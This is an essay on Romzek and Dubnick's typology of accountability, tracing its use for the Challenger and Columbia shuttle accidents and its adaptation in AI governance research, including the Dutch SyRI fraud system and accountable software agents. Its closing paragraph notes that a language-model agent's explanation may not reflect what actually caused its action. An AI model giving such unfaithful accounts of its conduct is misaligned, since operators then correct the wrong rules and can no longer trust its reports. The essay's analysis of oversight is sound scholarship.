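# Romzek and Dubnick's four types of accountability and their use in AI governance

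## The four types of accountability and how they are told apart

Romzek and Dubnick's typology of accountability comes from the study of public administration. It divides the demands that people make on an organisation into four types, according to whether the control behind a demand lies inside or outside the organisation and how tight that control is. The typology began as an attempt to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The morning was unusually cold, and a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets failed and let out hot gas. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) recounts that engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued unsuccessfully against the launch in an emergency teleconference with NASA the night before. A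 presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident.

In *Accountability in the Public Sector* (1987), Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick criticized the Rogers Commission for concentrating too narrowly on technical and managerial causes, namely the seal and the decisions people made about it. They wanted an institutional analysis as well, one that starts from NASA's place in the American political system and the many different expectations it faces there. They argued that many of NASA's technical and managerial problems came from its efforts to meet legitimate demands. Their criticism is a little harsh, since the Rogers report also found that NASA was under political pressure to launch often, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. But explaining why an agency gives way to one kind of pressure and resists another requires a way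 to tell the kinds apart, which the 1987 article offered. The article won the Mosher Award for that year's best article in *Public Administration Review*, according to Romzek's curriculum vitae at American University.

### Accountability as the management of expectations

Most people who call for accountability mean answerability. Someone in authority can ask an official to account for what happened, and a reward or penalty follows. *Living Accountability*, a retrospective lecture by Romzek (2015) on her work on the subject, gives this as the word's simplest sense. Researchers long studied accountability this way too. According to Reddick, Demir and Perlman (2020), in *Horizontal, Vertical, and Hybrid*, the traditional analysis had two parties, one who appoints and delegates and one who accepts the appointment and complies.

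Romzek and Dubnick defined accountability more broadly. As Reddick and colleagues paraphrase their definition, it is the means by which a public agency manages the diverse expectations that arise inside and outside it. Six years later, Dubnick and Romzek (1993) included expectations in their title, *Accountability and the Centrality of Expectations in American Public Administration*. On this view, the agency answers questions but also helps form the standard that others will apply to it, starting before there is any performance to judge.

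Romzek illustrates the management of expectations with General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American troops in the first Iraq war. Before the fighting, he worked to make the American public expect heavy casualties, arguing that Iraq's Republican Guard was highly capable. When his troops defeated the Iraqis within days, he looked like a master tactician. An inquiry into answerability would examine the campaign, while an inquiry into the management of expectations would also examine his forecast.

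The same story shows a weakness in the definition, though Romzek does not tell it for that purpose. A general who lowers expectations has managed them, and so meets the definition, without explaining anything to anyone. Readers who want accountability to be a check on power will find this too broad, and many later writers, including Mark Bovens, prefer a narrower definition based on the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. The advantage of the wider definition is that it also covers an engineer who checks a calculation twice because the profession expects it, even if nobody ever calls that engineer to a hearing.

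The two senses can be used together. *Improving accountability through alignment*, an article on academic health science centres in England, adopts the management of expectations as its concept of accountability but, for practical purposes, looks for relationships in which someone has to answer for performance. Dubnick later treated answerability as one form among several, and in *Accountability and ethics* (2003) he listed it beside blameworthiness, liability and attributability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports a different set of four from his work, which pairs liability with the legal setting, answerability with the organisational, responsibility with the professional and responsiveness with the political. These settings closely match the four types of 1987, and on that reading answerability is roughly what a boss demands.

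### Two dimensions, four types

The four types differ in whether the power to set and enforce expectations lies inside or outside the agency, and in how closely whoever holds it controls what the agency does. High control means frequent intervention across a wide range of the agency's work, while low control leaves staff a good deal of discretion.

Scholars had argued about the first question for decades. Reddick and colleagues describe a debate in the 1930s and early 1940s between Carl Friedrich, who held that responsible administration depends on officials' own professional standards and sense of duty, and Herman Finer, who trusted only external checks. The second question divides external and internal control into two types each. An external check may be a binding statute or only the public's displeasure, and internal control may come from a supervisor's order or an engineer's training.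 The table follows Imperial's summary of the typology in *Accountability*, a set of notes for a university course in public administration.

| Type | Source of control | Degree of control | Relationship | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical ("bureaucratic" in 1987) | Internal | High | Superior and subordinate | Supervision |
| Legal | External | High | Lawmaker and law executor (principal and agent) | Fiduciary or contractual duty |
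| Professional | Internal | Low | Layperson and expert | Deference to expertise |
| Political | External | Low | Constituent and representative | Responsiveness to constituents |

Hierarchical accountability is the type most employees know. Top managers set priorities and use standard procedures and close supervision to make staff follow them. For example, top management at the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers, set a two-week deadline for giving patients appointments. Romzek mentions this case because staff gamed the appointment system to evade the deadline. This is a constant risk with hierarchical accountability, because most of what superiors know comes from their subordinates' reports.

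Legal accountability involves control that is just as tight, but is held by an outsider who can impose formal sanctions or hold the agency to a contract. Typically the outsider makes a law and the agency has to carry it out. The agency's duty is either contractual or fiduciary (a duty to act on another's behalf and in their interest). For example, a city that discharges sewage into a river must meet the Clean Water Act's requirements. If it doesn't, a group such as the Natural Resources Defense Council can sue, and a court can make the city comply.

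Professional accountability reverses the usual direction of authority, because the manager is a layperson who defers to expert subordinates. The head of a state highway department, for example, does not tell the bridge engineers how much weight a girder will bear. Experts remain accountable even though the manager exercises little control over them. Imperial notes that skilled employees expect to answer for their actions but insist on the latitude to do the job as well as they can. Their work is judged by the standards of their profession, and the manager's role is to hire people who know those standards and give them a fair amount of discretion.

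Political accountability is looser in a different way, because the agency tries to satisfy constituents who have no power to direct its work in detail: the public, elected officials, and the people it serves. American legislators, for example, spend much of their time on casework. A member of Congress writes to an agency about a constituent whose pension has not arrived, and the agency gives the file special attention even though the letter has no legal force. If Congress then passes a statute changing the pension rules, the agency is legally accountable to the same legislature, so the outsider's identity does not reliably show which type of accountability applies. Imperial also raises the question of whom an official represents, which the grid leaves open. An agency head may owe responsiveness to the public or to the elected politician who made the appointment, and the two can want opposite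 things.

The first type has two names. Romzek and Dubnick called it "bureaucratic" in 1987 and "hierarchical" in later work. The exact date of the change is uncertain. Imperial takes the four types from Romzek and Dubnick's *Issues of Accountability in Flexible Personnel Systems* (1994) and labels this one "Hierarchical/Bureaucratic". That makes 1994 the most likely date, though Imperial may have combined the two names for students' convenience. The type's position on both dimensions stayed the same. "Hierarchical" is the better name because every public agency is a bureaucracy, whichever type of accountability prevails there, and because Reddick and colleagues use "bureaucratic accountability" as a heading for both vertical and horizontal forms.

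### Two hard cases

Professional discipline is harder to classify than the earlier examples. Suppose that an engineer at the highway department signs off a faulty design, and the licensing board withdraws the engineer's licence. The board is enforcing professional standards, which suggests the professional type. But it is also outside the department and can impose formal sanctions, which fits the legal type as Imperial's summary defines it. Imperial also sorts mechanisms by a separate scheme (internal or external, formal or informal), which splits the professions. It counts professional standards, which members must follow or risk losing their certification, as internal, and monitoring by professional associations as external.

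The puzzle is easier to resolve if one classifies relationships rather than the profession. The department's deference to its engineer is professional accountability, and the board's control over the engineer is legal accountability or something very close to it. The fit is still imperfect because the grid concerns control over an agency, while the board controls a person. The board can end an engineer's career but has no say in which bridges the department builds, so it can influence the agency only through the people the agency employs.

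An inspector general presents nearly the reverse problem. Most American federal agencies have such an office, which investigates wrongdoing and can trigger criminal proceedings, and Imperial lists it among the internal controls. Yet federal inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency, which makes a large part of the control external. The degree of control is also hard to settle, because an inspector general can examine an agency's records in minute detail but cannot order it to change a programme. Applied mechanically, the typology would place an internal office without the power to command in the professional cell. That is plainly wrong, because an agency has an investigator precisely where deference to the staff is not enough.

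In the typology, "source" means where the power to set and enforce expectations lies, regardless of where the person who does the checking is located. An inspector general's report can lead to legal control, if Congress responds by tightening a statute, or to hierarchical control, if the agency head responds by disciplining a manager. In both cases the inspector general supplies the evidence, but Congress or the agency head exercises the decisive power. It therefore seems better to treat the inspector general's office as an instrument that several types of accountability share than to assign it to one.

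### One agency, several types

The four types exclude one another only for a single relationship at a given time. Even then, deciding whether control is high or low takes judgement, because control varies by degree and the grid has only two levels. The four types also may not cover every case. In her lecture, Romzek describes an informal accountability that grows out of shared goals and repeated dealings between people, and one of her examples is a whistleblower who is shunned by colleagues. This pressure comes from inside the organisation, but it seems to fit neither internal type, because the colleagues are not superiors giving orders and shunning is hardly deference to expertise.

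Romzek and Dubnick wrote that an agency as a whole operates under several types of accountability at once, all of them in common use and all responding to legitimate demands. The Veterans Administration is an ordinary example. Its doctors follow medical standards, its managers set deadlines, statutes determine which veterans can receive care, and when the scandal over hidden waiting lists broke in 2014, members of Congress called for officials to be fired.

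Romzek traces her interest in the subject to a smaller case. A city administrator received an award at a lunch of the regional chapter of the American Society for Public Administration, and the city commission fired the administrator that evening. In her view, the administrator had several stakeholders and could not please them all. On the grid, the award seems to reflect professional accountability. The dismissal is harder to place because a city commission is both the administrator's employer and the voters' representative, so it may have been enforcing hierarchical accountability, political accountability or both.

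Some survey evidence suggests that it is normal for officials to be accountable in several directions at once. Reddick and colleagues surveyed a national sample of American city managers and analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates underlying attitudes from groups of related responses. They found both vertical accountability, to superiors, and horizontal accountability, to parties who are not superiors. Their model did not include the four types, so the study leaves open whether four is the right number of directions and whether source and degree of control are the best way to distinguish them.

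Romzek and Dubnick did not think an agency could choose one type of accountability and decline the rest, since each demand on it is legitimate. But they thought combining them had drawbacks. Romzek later wrote that answering for performance takes time and money and often means trading one reporting relationship against another. A manager who spends the week on a legislator's inquiries and a superior's targets has less time for the engineers. Romzek and Dubnick believed that professional accountability at NASA had lost ground to political and bureaucratic demands in this way.

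## What the typology says caused the Challenger accident

Romzek and Dubnick argued that NASA's decision to launch *Challenger* resulted partly from a decline in professional accountability. The agency relied on this type of accountability in the 1960s, and they considered it NASA's strength. Later, they argued, NASA put more effort into satisfying politicians and supervising its own staff, which distracted it from its engineers' standards. They offered this explanation alongside the Rogers Commission's, so evidence of a bad seal or a bad manager does not refute it.

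### From Apollo to the shuttle

Much of the best evidence for the argument came later, from people who had their own explanations. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) describes an "original technical culture" in the Apollo years, when Congress gave NASA a blank cheque and strict engineering standards governed its decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which examined the loss of a second shuttle, also wrote that NASA prized deference to its working engineers in that period. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vaughan joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006). Professional accountability also didn't guarantee safety, since a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967.

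Political support for space exploration shrank after Apollo, and NASA barely won approval for the shuttle. It had promised Congress a vehicle that would fly routinely and largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites. That required frequent launches, so NASA had to keep to its schedule to protect its budget. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the test period over and the shuttle "operational". The whole agency felt pressure to fly, and Congress didn't have to order any particular launch to create it. In the typology, this pressure is political accountability.

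Hierarchical control grew at the same time. For each launch, NASA and its contractors used rules and signatures to coordinate work on 60 million components and thousands of countdown activities. New laws also required more reporting from every federal agency. Vaughan calls all of this "bureaucratic accountability", but in the typology a supervisor's rule about forms is hierarchical, while a reporting duty in a statute, or a contract with Thiokol, is closer to legal accountability. Romzek and Dubnick blamed the political and bureaucratic types, but the growth of contracting suggests that they should have given the legal type more attention.

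*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) suggests that these demands did distract people from engineering. It quotes a manager of the booster project who spent far more of each day on parachutes than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost money, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". The project's staff also worked overtime to keep up with the paperwork. Once the shuttle counted as operational, developmental testing became impossible, so engineers could not stop to find out why the joint behaved as it did. A launch in January 1985, after three very cold nights, produced the worst O-ring damage up to then, but nobody hurried to collect temperature data because nobody expected such cold again.

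Higher levels of the hierarchy also heard less about the engineers' doubts. Before each flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review with four tiers. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the highest, the same material took up two pages and ten minutes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA also lowered the joint's official ranking from "Criticality 1", which was based on the consequences of failure, to "1-R" because it considered the second O-ring a backup. In the month before the launch, NASA closed the joint problem in its reporting system.

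### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people at Thiokol in Utah, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed the forecast by telephone for two and a half hours. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. They had prepared their charts in a rush, and some of the data weakened their case. Some indicated that the rings would hold at 30°F, and some showed problems on the warmest launch, at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, challenged the analysis and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

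The Thiokol group then left the call to confer. A senior vice president told the managers to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. Four managers reversed the recommendation, and the engineers had no vote. When the call resumed, a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add. Nobody spoke, so people at the other two sites did not learn that Thiokol's engineers still objected. No safety representative took part, because nobody had thought to call one. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine.

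The remark about hats closely matches the change that Romzek and Dubnick had in mind, from the expert's judgement to the superior's. But the change took place inside Thiokol, a company that depended on NASA for business and did not want to answer for a delay. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Marshall's engineers then accepted the new recommendation out of deference to the contractor's expertise. From NASA's side, the last step therefore looked like professional accountability. Because the grid classifies the demands on one agency, it can easily leave out what happened between the two organisations.

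### Whether professional accountability suited NASA

The argument also depends on professional accountability having been the right type for NASA, not merely an older one. Romzek and Dubnick judge whether a type fits an agency by the agency's tasks, management and institutional setting.

NASA's tasks give the premise its best support. The shuttle was still an experimental vehicle, whatever NASA called it, and it came back from each flight with damage that engineers had to analyse afresh. Nobody could write rules in advance for all of it. Senior managers also depended on lower-level engineers to understand the risks, so closer supervision could add little knowledge. The institutional setting counts against the premise, because an agency that asks Congress for money every year has to care what Congress wants. The test therefore shows a conflict between the demands of NASA's work and those of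 its institutional setting, but it does not settle how much safety or political support the agency should give up when it cannot have both.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan began her research in 1986 looking for a case of organisational misconduct. She expected to find one in the Challenger accident because the Rogers Commission had described managers who broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Her sources came to include more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In the thirteenth month, she examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that each action had complied with NASA's rules.

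One of the misunderstandings was about the word "waive". After severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before every remaining flight up to *Challenger*. Vaughan found that a launch constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed document recording an exception after that review. Members of the Commission took the waivers to mean that he had ignored the constraint.

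Vaughan instead found what she called "the normalization of deviance". Engineers discovered damage that the design did not allow for and at first treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the second O-ring would hold if the first failed, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. After a successful flight, that decision became a precedent for accepting a little more damage next time. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and the engineers took the regularity as evidence that they understood the joint.

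Unlike Romzek and Dubnick's account, this one explains why engineers and managers agreed for years before the *Challenger* launch. The engineers who opposed that launch had themselves written the assessments that recommended the earlier flights. If political and hierarchical demands had simply overridden the engineers, the record should contain years of objections that managers overruled. The Commission missed the agreement partly because, of the 15 working engineers on the call, it heard the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favoured it. Schedule pressure is also hard to reconcile with how often NASA postponed launches. It had already delayed *Challenger* three times and the mission before it seven times.

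Romzek and Dubnick better explain why the schedule was so tight and why nobody had time to investigate a joint that seemed to work, though Vaughan largely agrees with them on this. She names "political accountability" and "bureaucratic accountability" as two of the pressures that shaped the engineers' decisions. She traces the first to how NASA sold the shuttle to Congress, and the second to the growing network of contractors and the Reagan administration's demand for more accountability from every agency.

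Vaughan disagrees with Romzek and Dubnick mainly about the professionals. She holds that the old technical culture survived into the shuttle years and contributed to the disaster, because under it launch decisions required numbers and excluded intuition. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly, said he had "no data to quantify" his concern. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis they had presented was flawed. Vaughan adds that engineers learn in training to accept cost limits, production goals and the authority of superiors. If she is right, more deference to engineers would not have stopped the flights of 1985, since engineers recommended them.

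That objection is serious but not decisive. An agency run by professional standards might have paid for the temperature tests a year earlier. It might also have kept the proper burden of proof, which required engineers to show that a launch was safe. In the teleconference, managers reversed that burden and required engineers to show that the launch was unsafe, which was nearly impossible without the tests. The profession's insistence on data did harm only after that reversal.

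Boisjoly told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book on the accident, Allinson complained that she reduced the launch decision to administrators following routine. The complaint is strongest for the private discussion at Thiokol, where four people changed a recommendation without any new data. It also applies to Romzek and Dubnick, because conflicting demands on an agency do not explain why those four gave way.

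### Heimann's explanation

An agency can err by launching when it should have waited or by waiting when it could have launched. The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann developed a theory of organisational reliability that covers both errors in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. He started from Martin Landau's work on redundancy, the use of duplicate parts or offices so that one failure does not make the whole system fail.

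Requiring two reviewers to approve a launch, instead of letting either approve it alone, blocks more unsafe launches but also more safe ones. Suppose that the reviewers work independently, and that each approves 10% of unsafe launches and rejects 10% of safe ones. If both must approve, only 1% of unsafe launches go ahead (0.1 × 0.1), but the agency needlessly stops 19% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either can approve alone, 19% of unsafe launches go ahead and the agency stops only 1% of safe ones.

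The typology doesn't account for the delays that caution would have caused. Thiokol's proposed limit of 53°F would have applied to every later launch, and Marshall's managers saw that it would disrupt the schedule. Romzek and Dubnick can attribute the managers' resistance to political accountability, but their typology provides no way to determine how many needless delays NASA should have accepted to be safer.

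A theory of structure has more trouble explaining the Flight Readiness Review, which required the signatures of all responsible parties. Requiring several signatures should make wrongful launches rare if the reviewers are independent, but NASA's were not, because each tier relied on the analysis it received from below. If each of two reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a launch, the chance that both do is 1% when they judge independently, but 10% when they rely on the same faulty chart and make the same mistake. Vaughan fills this gap in the theory by explaining how the faulty analysis came to look sound to everyone who signed it.

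Heimann's explanation is also compatible with the typology. Heimann's later book compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration and has a chapter on the shifting political incentives at both agencies. Political accountability can determine which of two errors an agency fears more, and the agency may then adopt a structure that guards against that error but leaves it more exposed to the other.

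### The reforms and the loss of *Columbia*

Romzek and Dubnick warned in 1987 that the reforms under way at NASA continued the trend away from professional accountability and were "just as likely to exacerbate" the agency's problems as to improve its performance. The forecast about performance is almost impossible to refute because it allows for both success and failure, but it is easier to check whether the reforms continued the trend.

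The evidence on that point is mixed. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from Houston to headquarters, changed its procedures and set up systems to track every anomaly. These changes strengthened the hierarchy. But NASA also let engineers attend every level of the Flight Readiness Review, instead of only the lower ones, and brought astronauts into management, which gave experts more of a voice. The Rogers Commission had wanted an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw.

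*Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of foam insulation had struck its left wing, and engineers had asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers cancelled one request and apologised to the Defense Department because it had not gone through "proper channels". They told another team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images without explaining how to do so. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that allegiance to hierarchy and procedure had replaced deference to engineers' expertise. The board used the phrase "bureaucratic accountability", but cited Howard McCurdy's work on NASA's culture rather than the 1987 article.

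This strongly supports Romzek and Dubnick's diagnosis of NASA, but it gives much weaker support to their warning about the reforms. The board found that later management decisions, made under government pressure to cut costs, had undone many of the changes made after *Challenger*. NASA reduced its staff and handed more safety work to contractors. Because the second accident happened after many of the reforms had been undone, it is poor evidence against them. The shuttle also flew 87 missions between the two accidents without a major incident.

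The managers' conduct also complicates the diagnosis. They held engineers to strict protocol, but the team in charge of the mission did not meet regularly and let informal influence shape its decisions. A tile expert persuaded the team that the foam was harmless, although he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the material on the wing's leading edge. The managers were therefore under too little hierarchical accountability, even though the engineers were under too much. Requiring the managers to meet regularly and hear dissent would have been more hierarchical, and it might have helped.

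### Evidence beyond one accident

A single case can refute a general claim. If Vaughan is right that NASA followed its launch rules and still lost *Challenger*, then following those rules did not ensure safety. A case can also show how a cause might work, as the shrinking packages of charts do, but not how much each cause contributed. NASA's budget, contractors, launch rate and vehicle all changed between Apollo and the shuttle, and nobody can test how the shuttle programme would have fared under the accountability of the 1960s. *Columbia* provides a second accident, but it involved the same agency and type of vehicle.

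Romzek and Ingraham (2000) applied the approach to the US Air Force in *Cross pressures of accountability*, a study of the April 1996 crash in Croatia of a military transport plane carrying Ron Brown, the US Secretary of Commerce. They interviewed members of the Air Force board that investigated the crash and read the board's reports and the testimony given to it. They found that officers worked under several accountability relationships with different standards of behaviour. The Air Force's rhetoric and working conditions encouraged officers to show initiative, but when something went wrong, it judged them by a cautious, rules-based standard.

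The study supports the idea that individuals face conflicting expectations and that the balance among them can change abruptly after a failure. It does not test whether the wrong mix of accountability causes accidents, because Romzek and Ingraham chose a flight that had crashed. Military crews presumably fly many other flights safely under the same conflicting pressures.

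## How AI research has used and changed the typology

Few AI studies sort their cases by Romzek and Dubnick's four types. Researchers more often cite the 1987 article for a general point about accountability and then use Mark Bovens's narrower definition or a different list of types. This changes what they look for, since Romzek and Dubnick asked who controls an organisation and how tightly, whereas Bovens asked whether anyone has to answer for what they did.

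### Bovens's definition

In 2007 Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee, an ombudsman or the press. Bovens's definition became the usual one in research on algorithms.

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) examines accountability in public bodies that use algorithms to inform their decisions. Busuioc cites Romzek and Dubnick for the ideas that accountability is a relationship and that it involves trade-offs among other people's expectations, but does not use their four types. Busuioc instead divides the accountability process into three phases (information, explanation and consequences) and examines what can go wrong in each.

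One of Busuioc's examples is a proprietary algorithm that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. A defendant's lawyer lacks the information to challenge the score if the vendor keeps the model secret. Even with full access, the lawyer may get no explanation if the model is too complex to interpret. Busuioc therefore recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models. A complete account also has to cover what the judge did with the score.

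A researcher who used only the grid could miss these failures. The court's contract with the vendor would count as legal accountability, and deference to the judge's discretion would probably count as professional accountability. Both labels would apply whether or not anyone could explain the score.

Bovens's definition has a different gap, because it does not cover control over people before they act. Suppose that a police chief tells officers to patrol wherever an algorithm predicts crime, while residents of those streets want fewer patrols. On Romzek and Dubnick's grid, the chief's order is hierarchical accountability and the residents' objection is political, so a researcher can identify the conflict before any officer acts. A researcher who uses Bovens's definition could study how the officers later explain their conduct to the chief and the residents, but would need another concept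 to explain whose demand won.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, mention Romzek and Dubnick only in a footnote, among other taxonomies that use criteria such as the source and degree of supervision. They complain that European policy documents use "accountability" both for a general principle and for practices such as audits, and that this hides the political choice between different arrangements. In response, they build on Bovens and describe any accountability relationship by seven features: its context, the tasks it covers, the agent, the forum, the standards, the process and what follows from the judgement. They also distinguish four goals policymakers may have: making the agent comply with standards, having it report its conduct, overseeing it and enforcing a penalty. A policymaker can pursue one goal without the others, as when someone has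 the power to punish an agent but never hears its explanation.

Novelli and colleagues hold that a person who answers only to themselves is not accountable. This excludes part of what Romzek and Dubnick meant by professional accountability. By that standard, an engineer who double-checks a calculation only because the profession expects it has a moral responsibility but is not accountable. The stricter test prevents an organisation from presenting self-restraint as accountability, but it also leaves out a safeguard that matters when outsiders know too little to ask the right questions.

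They also separate the principal, who delegates a task, from the forum that hears the account, but then treat the two as one for simplicity. The grid would handle inspectors general better if it kept the two separate, because inspectors general hear accounts but leave the consequences to others.

### A Dutch welfare-fraud system

Between 2015 and 2019, Dutch municipalities used an algorithmic system named SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for possible welfare fraud. They used it only in poor neighbourhoods. The system could combine government records on employment, tax, debts, education, health insurance and much else.

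Scholars who follow Bovens usually classify accountability by the kind of forum. SyRI faced administrative accountability from independent supervisors, political accountability from parliament and municipal councils, social accountability from citizens and campaigners, and legal accountability from the courts. It also faced "mediatized" accountability from the press and broadcasters, which judged the system themselves and drew other forums' attention to it.

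In 2012 the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, advised against the proposed rules for SyRI because they doubted that such an intrusive measure was proportionate. The government revised the proposal, but the authority found in 2013 that this problem remained. Both houses of parliament then passed the rules without debate.

A coalition of civil society groups and individuals later requested documents about SyRI, learned little about how it worked, and sued the state in March 2018. It included two prominent writers among the plaintiffs so that they could argue the case on television. As press coverage grew, members of parliament began to question the government. Residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested, and the mayor cancelled the project there in July 2019. The newspaper *De Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not detected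 a single case of fraud. In February 2020 a court ruled that the legislation conflicted with the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges could not check how the risk model worked because the state had not disclosed it.

Parts of the SyRI case fit the four types easily. The court exercised legal accountability, since it was outside the government and its ruling was binding. The protests and parliamentary questions were political accountability. The mayor's decision was hierarchical control over the city's own project, though it was partly a response to political pressure. Professional accountability is almost absent. Nothing suggests that the state deferred to experts on whether the system worked, although the project team in Eindhoven found the data so poor that it had to work around SyRI for half of its investigation and did not use it for the other half.

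The Data Protection Authority is harder to place. It was outside the ministry and applied legal standards, but it could only advise on the legislation. Loose control from outside would make this political accountability, but that category poorly fits a regulator with no constituents. Its advice also had some influence, since the government had redesigned two earlier systems after its criticism. The press does not fit much better. Journalists could not set rules for the ministry, and their influence came mostly from making politicians pay attention.

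The grid also puts parliament and the welfare recipients in the same type, although parliament, unlike the recipients, could have stopped SyRI before it started. And it doesn't record timing, which was crucial here because the forum with the most power acted only after campaigners with very little power had gone to court.

SyRI also complicates the argument about *Challenger*. Romzek and Dubnick described demands that competed for NASA's attention, but in the Netherlands several forums made up for one another's weaknesses. The coalition could not bind the state, so it went to a court that could. The court did not think it was its job to decide whether the Netherlands should want such a system, and the press and parliament took up that question. Still, the ministry faced the kind of conflict Romzek and Dubnick had in mind. It had a legitimate duty to catch fraud and kept the model secret for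 that purpose, but the secrecy made it nearly impossible for citizens to challenge the results. The court accepted the aim but found that the state had not struck a fair balance.

### A different meaning of "political"

*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) uses three types of accountability from the policy scholars Peter Hupe and Michael Hill: political, professional and participatory. Its "political" accountability is the relationship between front-line staff and their supervisors, which Romzek and Dubnick call hierarchical. In their 1987 typology, political accountability involves politicians or voters. The paper's main example is Brazil's Environmental Military Police, whose commanders began to follow officers' work through digital dashboards and GPS data.

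Participatory accountability is closer to what Romzek and Dubnick call political accountability. It covers citizens' feedback and their participation in decisions. For example, the Norwegian chatbot Kommune-Kari answers residents' questions about municipal services, and staff study the anonymised conversations to learn what people struggle with. This can make a municipality more responsive, which is enough for Romzek and Dubnick to call it accountability. Bovens would not, because residents cannot use the chatbot to make an official justify anything.

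The table shows roughly how the lists correspond.

| Romzek and Dubnick | Types by forum, as applied to SyRI | Goldsmith and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | No equivalent | Political |
| Legal | Legal | No equivalent |
| Professional | No equivalent | Professional |
| Political | Political and social | Participatory |
| No clear equivalent | Administrative and mediatized | No equivalent |

Goldsmith and Yang use even the shared term "professional" slightly differently from Romzek and Dubnick. Goldsmith and Yang mean accountability to peers and professional associations, whereas Romzek and Dubnick put more weight on the manager who defers to an expert. Goldsmith and Yang also leave out legal accountability, which is a bigger problem given that a court struck down the rules behind SyRI.

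Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI could increase both discretion and accountability, which are commonly thought to conflict. Software can handle routine cases and leave a record that supervisors can check, while staff spend their time on cases that need judgement. But they don't specify which of the four types of accountability would increase. Any claim that AI increases accountability needs to do so, because discretion conflicts with hierarchical and legal accountability, while professional accountability depends on it.

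Their own cases suggest different effects on professional accountability. In Mölndal, a Swedish municipality, software took over routine checks on applications for social assistance. Caseworkers had more time for clients and still made the final decision where a case required judgement, so professional accountability probably increased. In Switzerland, an algorithm scored how employable each jobseeker was, and the scores nudged caseworkers towards the easier clients. A measure of efficiency displaced professional judgement about who needed help most.

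Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the AI systems that governments use into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. They reviewed recent, highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 41% of them drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. The Swedish software automated repetitive steps on structured data, so its effect on caseworkers may be a poor guide to a language model's effect.

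Software can also make the source of control harder to find. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which could discriminate against women on maternity leave. The rule might come from a statute, a manager's instruction or a programmer's guess, but the caseworker sees the same refusal. Someone would have to trace the rule to its source to classify the refusal as legal or hierarchical accountability. *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making* uses the term "entangled accountability" for what emerges when AI becomes tied up with an organisation's legal and administrative rules.

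### Whether an AI agent can be accountable

In 2020, Busuioc assumed that only people could be accountable for an algorithm. Algorithms in government at that time mostly advised a human decision-maker. AI agents carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, which raises the question of whether the agent itself could be accountable.

People hold one another to account partly to control conduct and partly to learn from failure. *Designing for Accountable Agents* argues that accountability could serve both purposes for software agents too. An agent would record what it knew at each decision, the options it considered and why it chose one. A person or another agent could then question the agent and change the rules it follows.

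The paper illustrates this with a fictional earthquake relief mission. A supply robot takes a longer route to let a rescue robot work, meets an unmapped obstacle and arrives hours late, when the wounded are in much worse condition. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow a request only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour for every robot and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones fail for lack of maintenance, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a technician.

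Nobody in this example punishes the robot or needs to, because the operator can use its answer to identify a bad rule and then correct that rule in every robot at once. No manager can correct all human staff at once. The proposal also allows agents to demand accounts from one another, which would help where there are too many agents for people to question.

But the example assumes that the robot's explanation is true. An operator can confirm from a log that a map was two hours old. Many agents now run on language models, however, and Goldsmith and Yang point out that these remain opaque even when they display their reasoning. The reason such an agent gives may not be what caused its action, so an operator who trusted it could change a rule that wasn't at fault.

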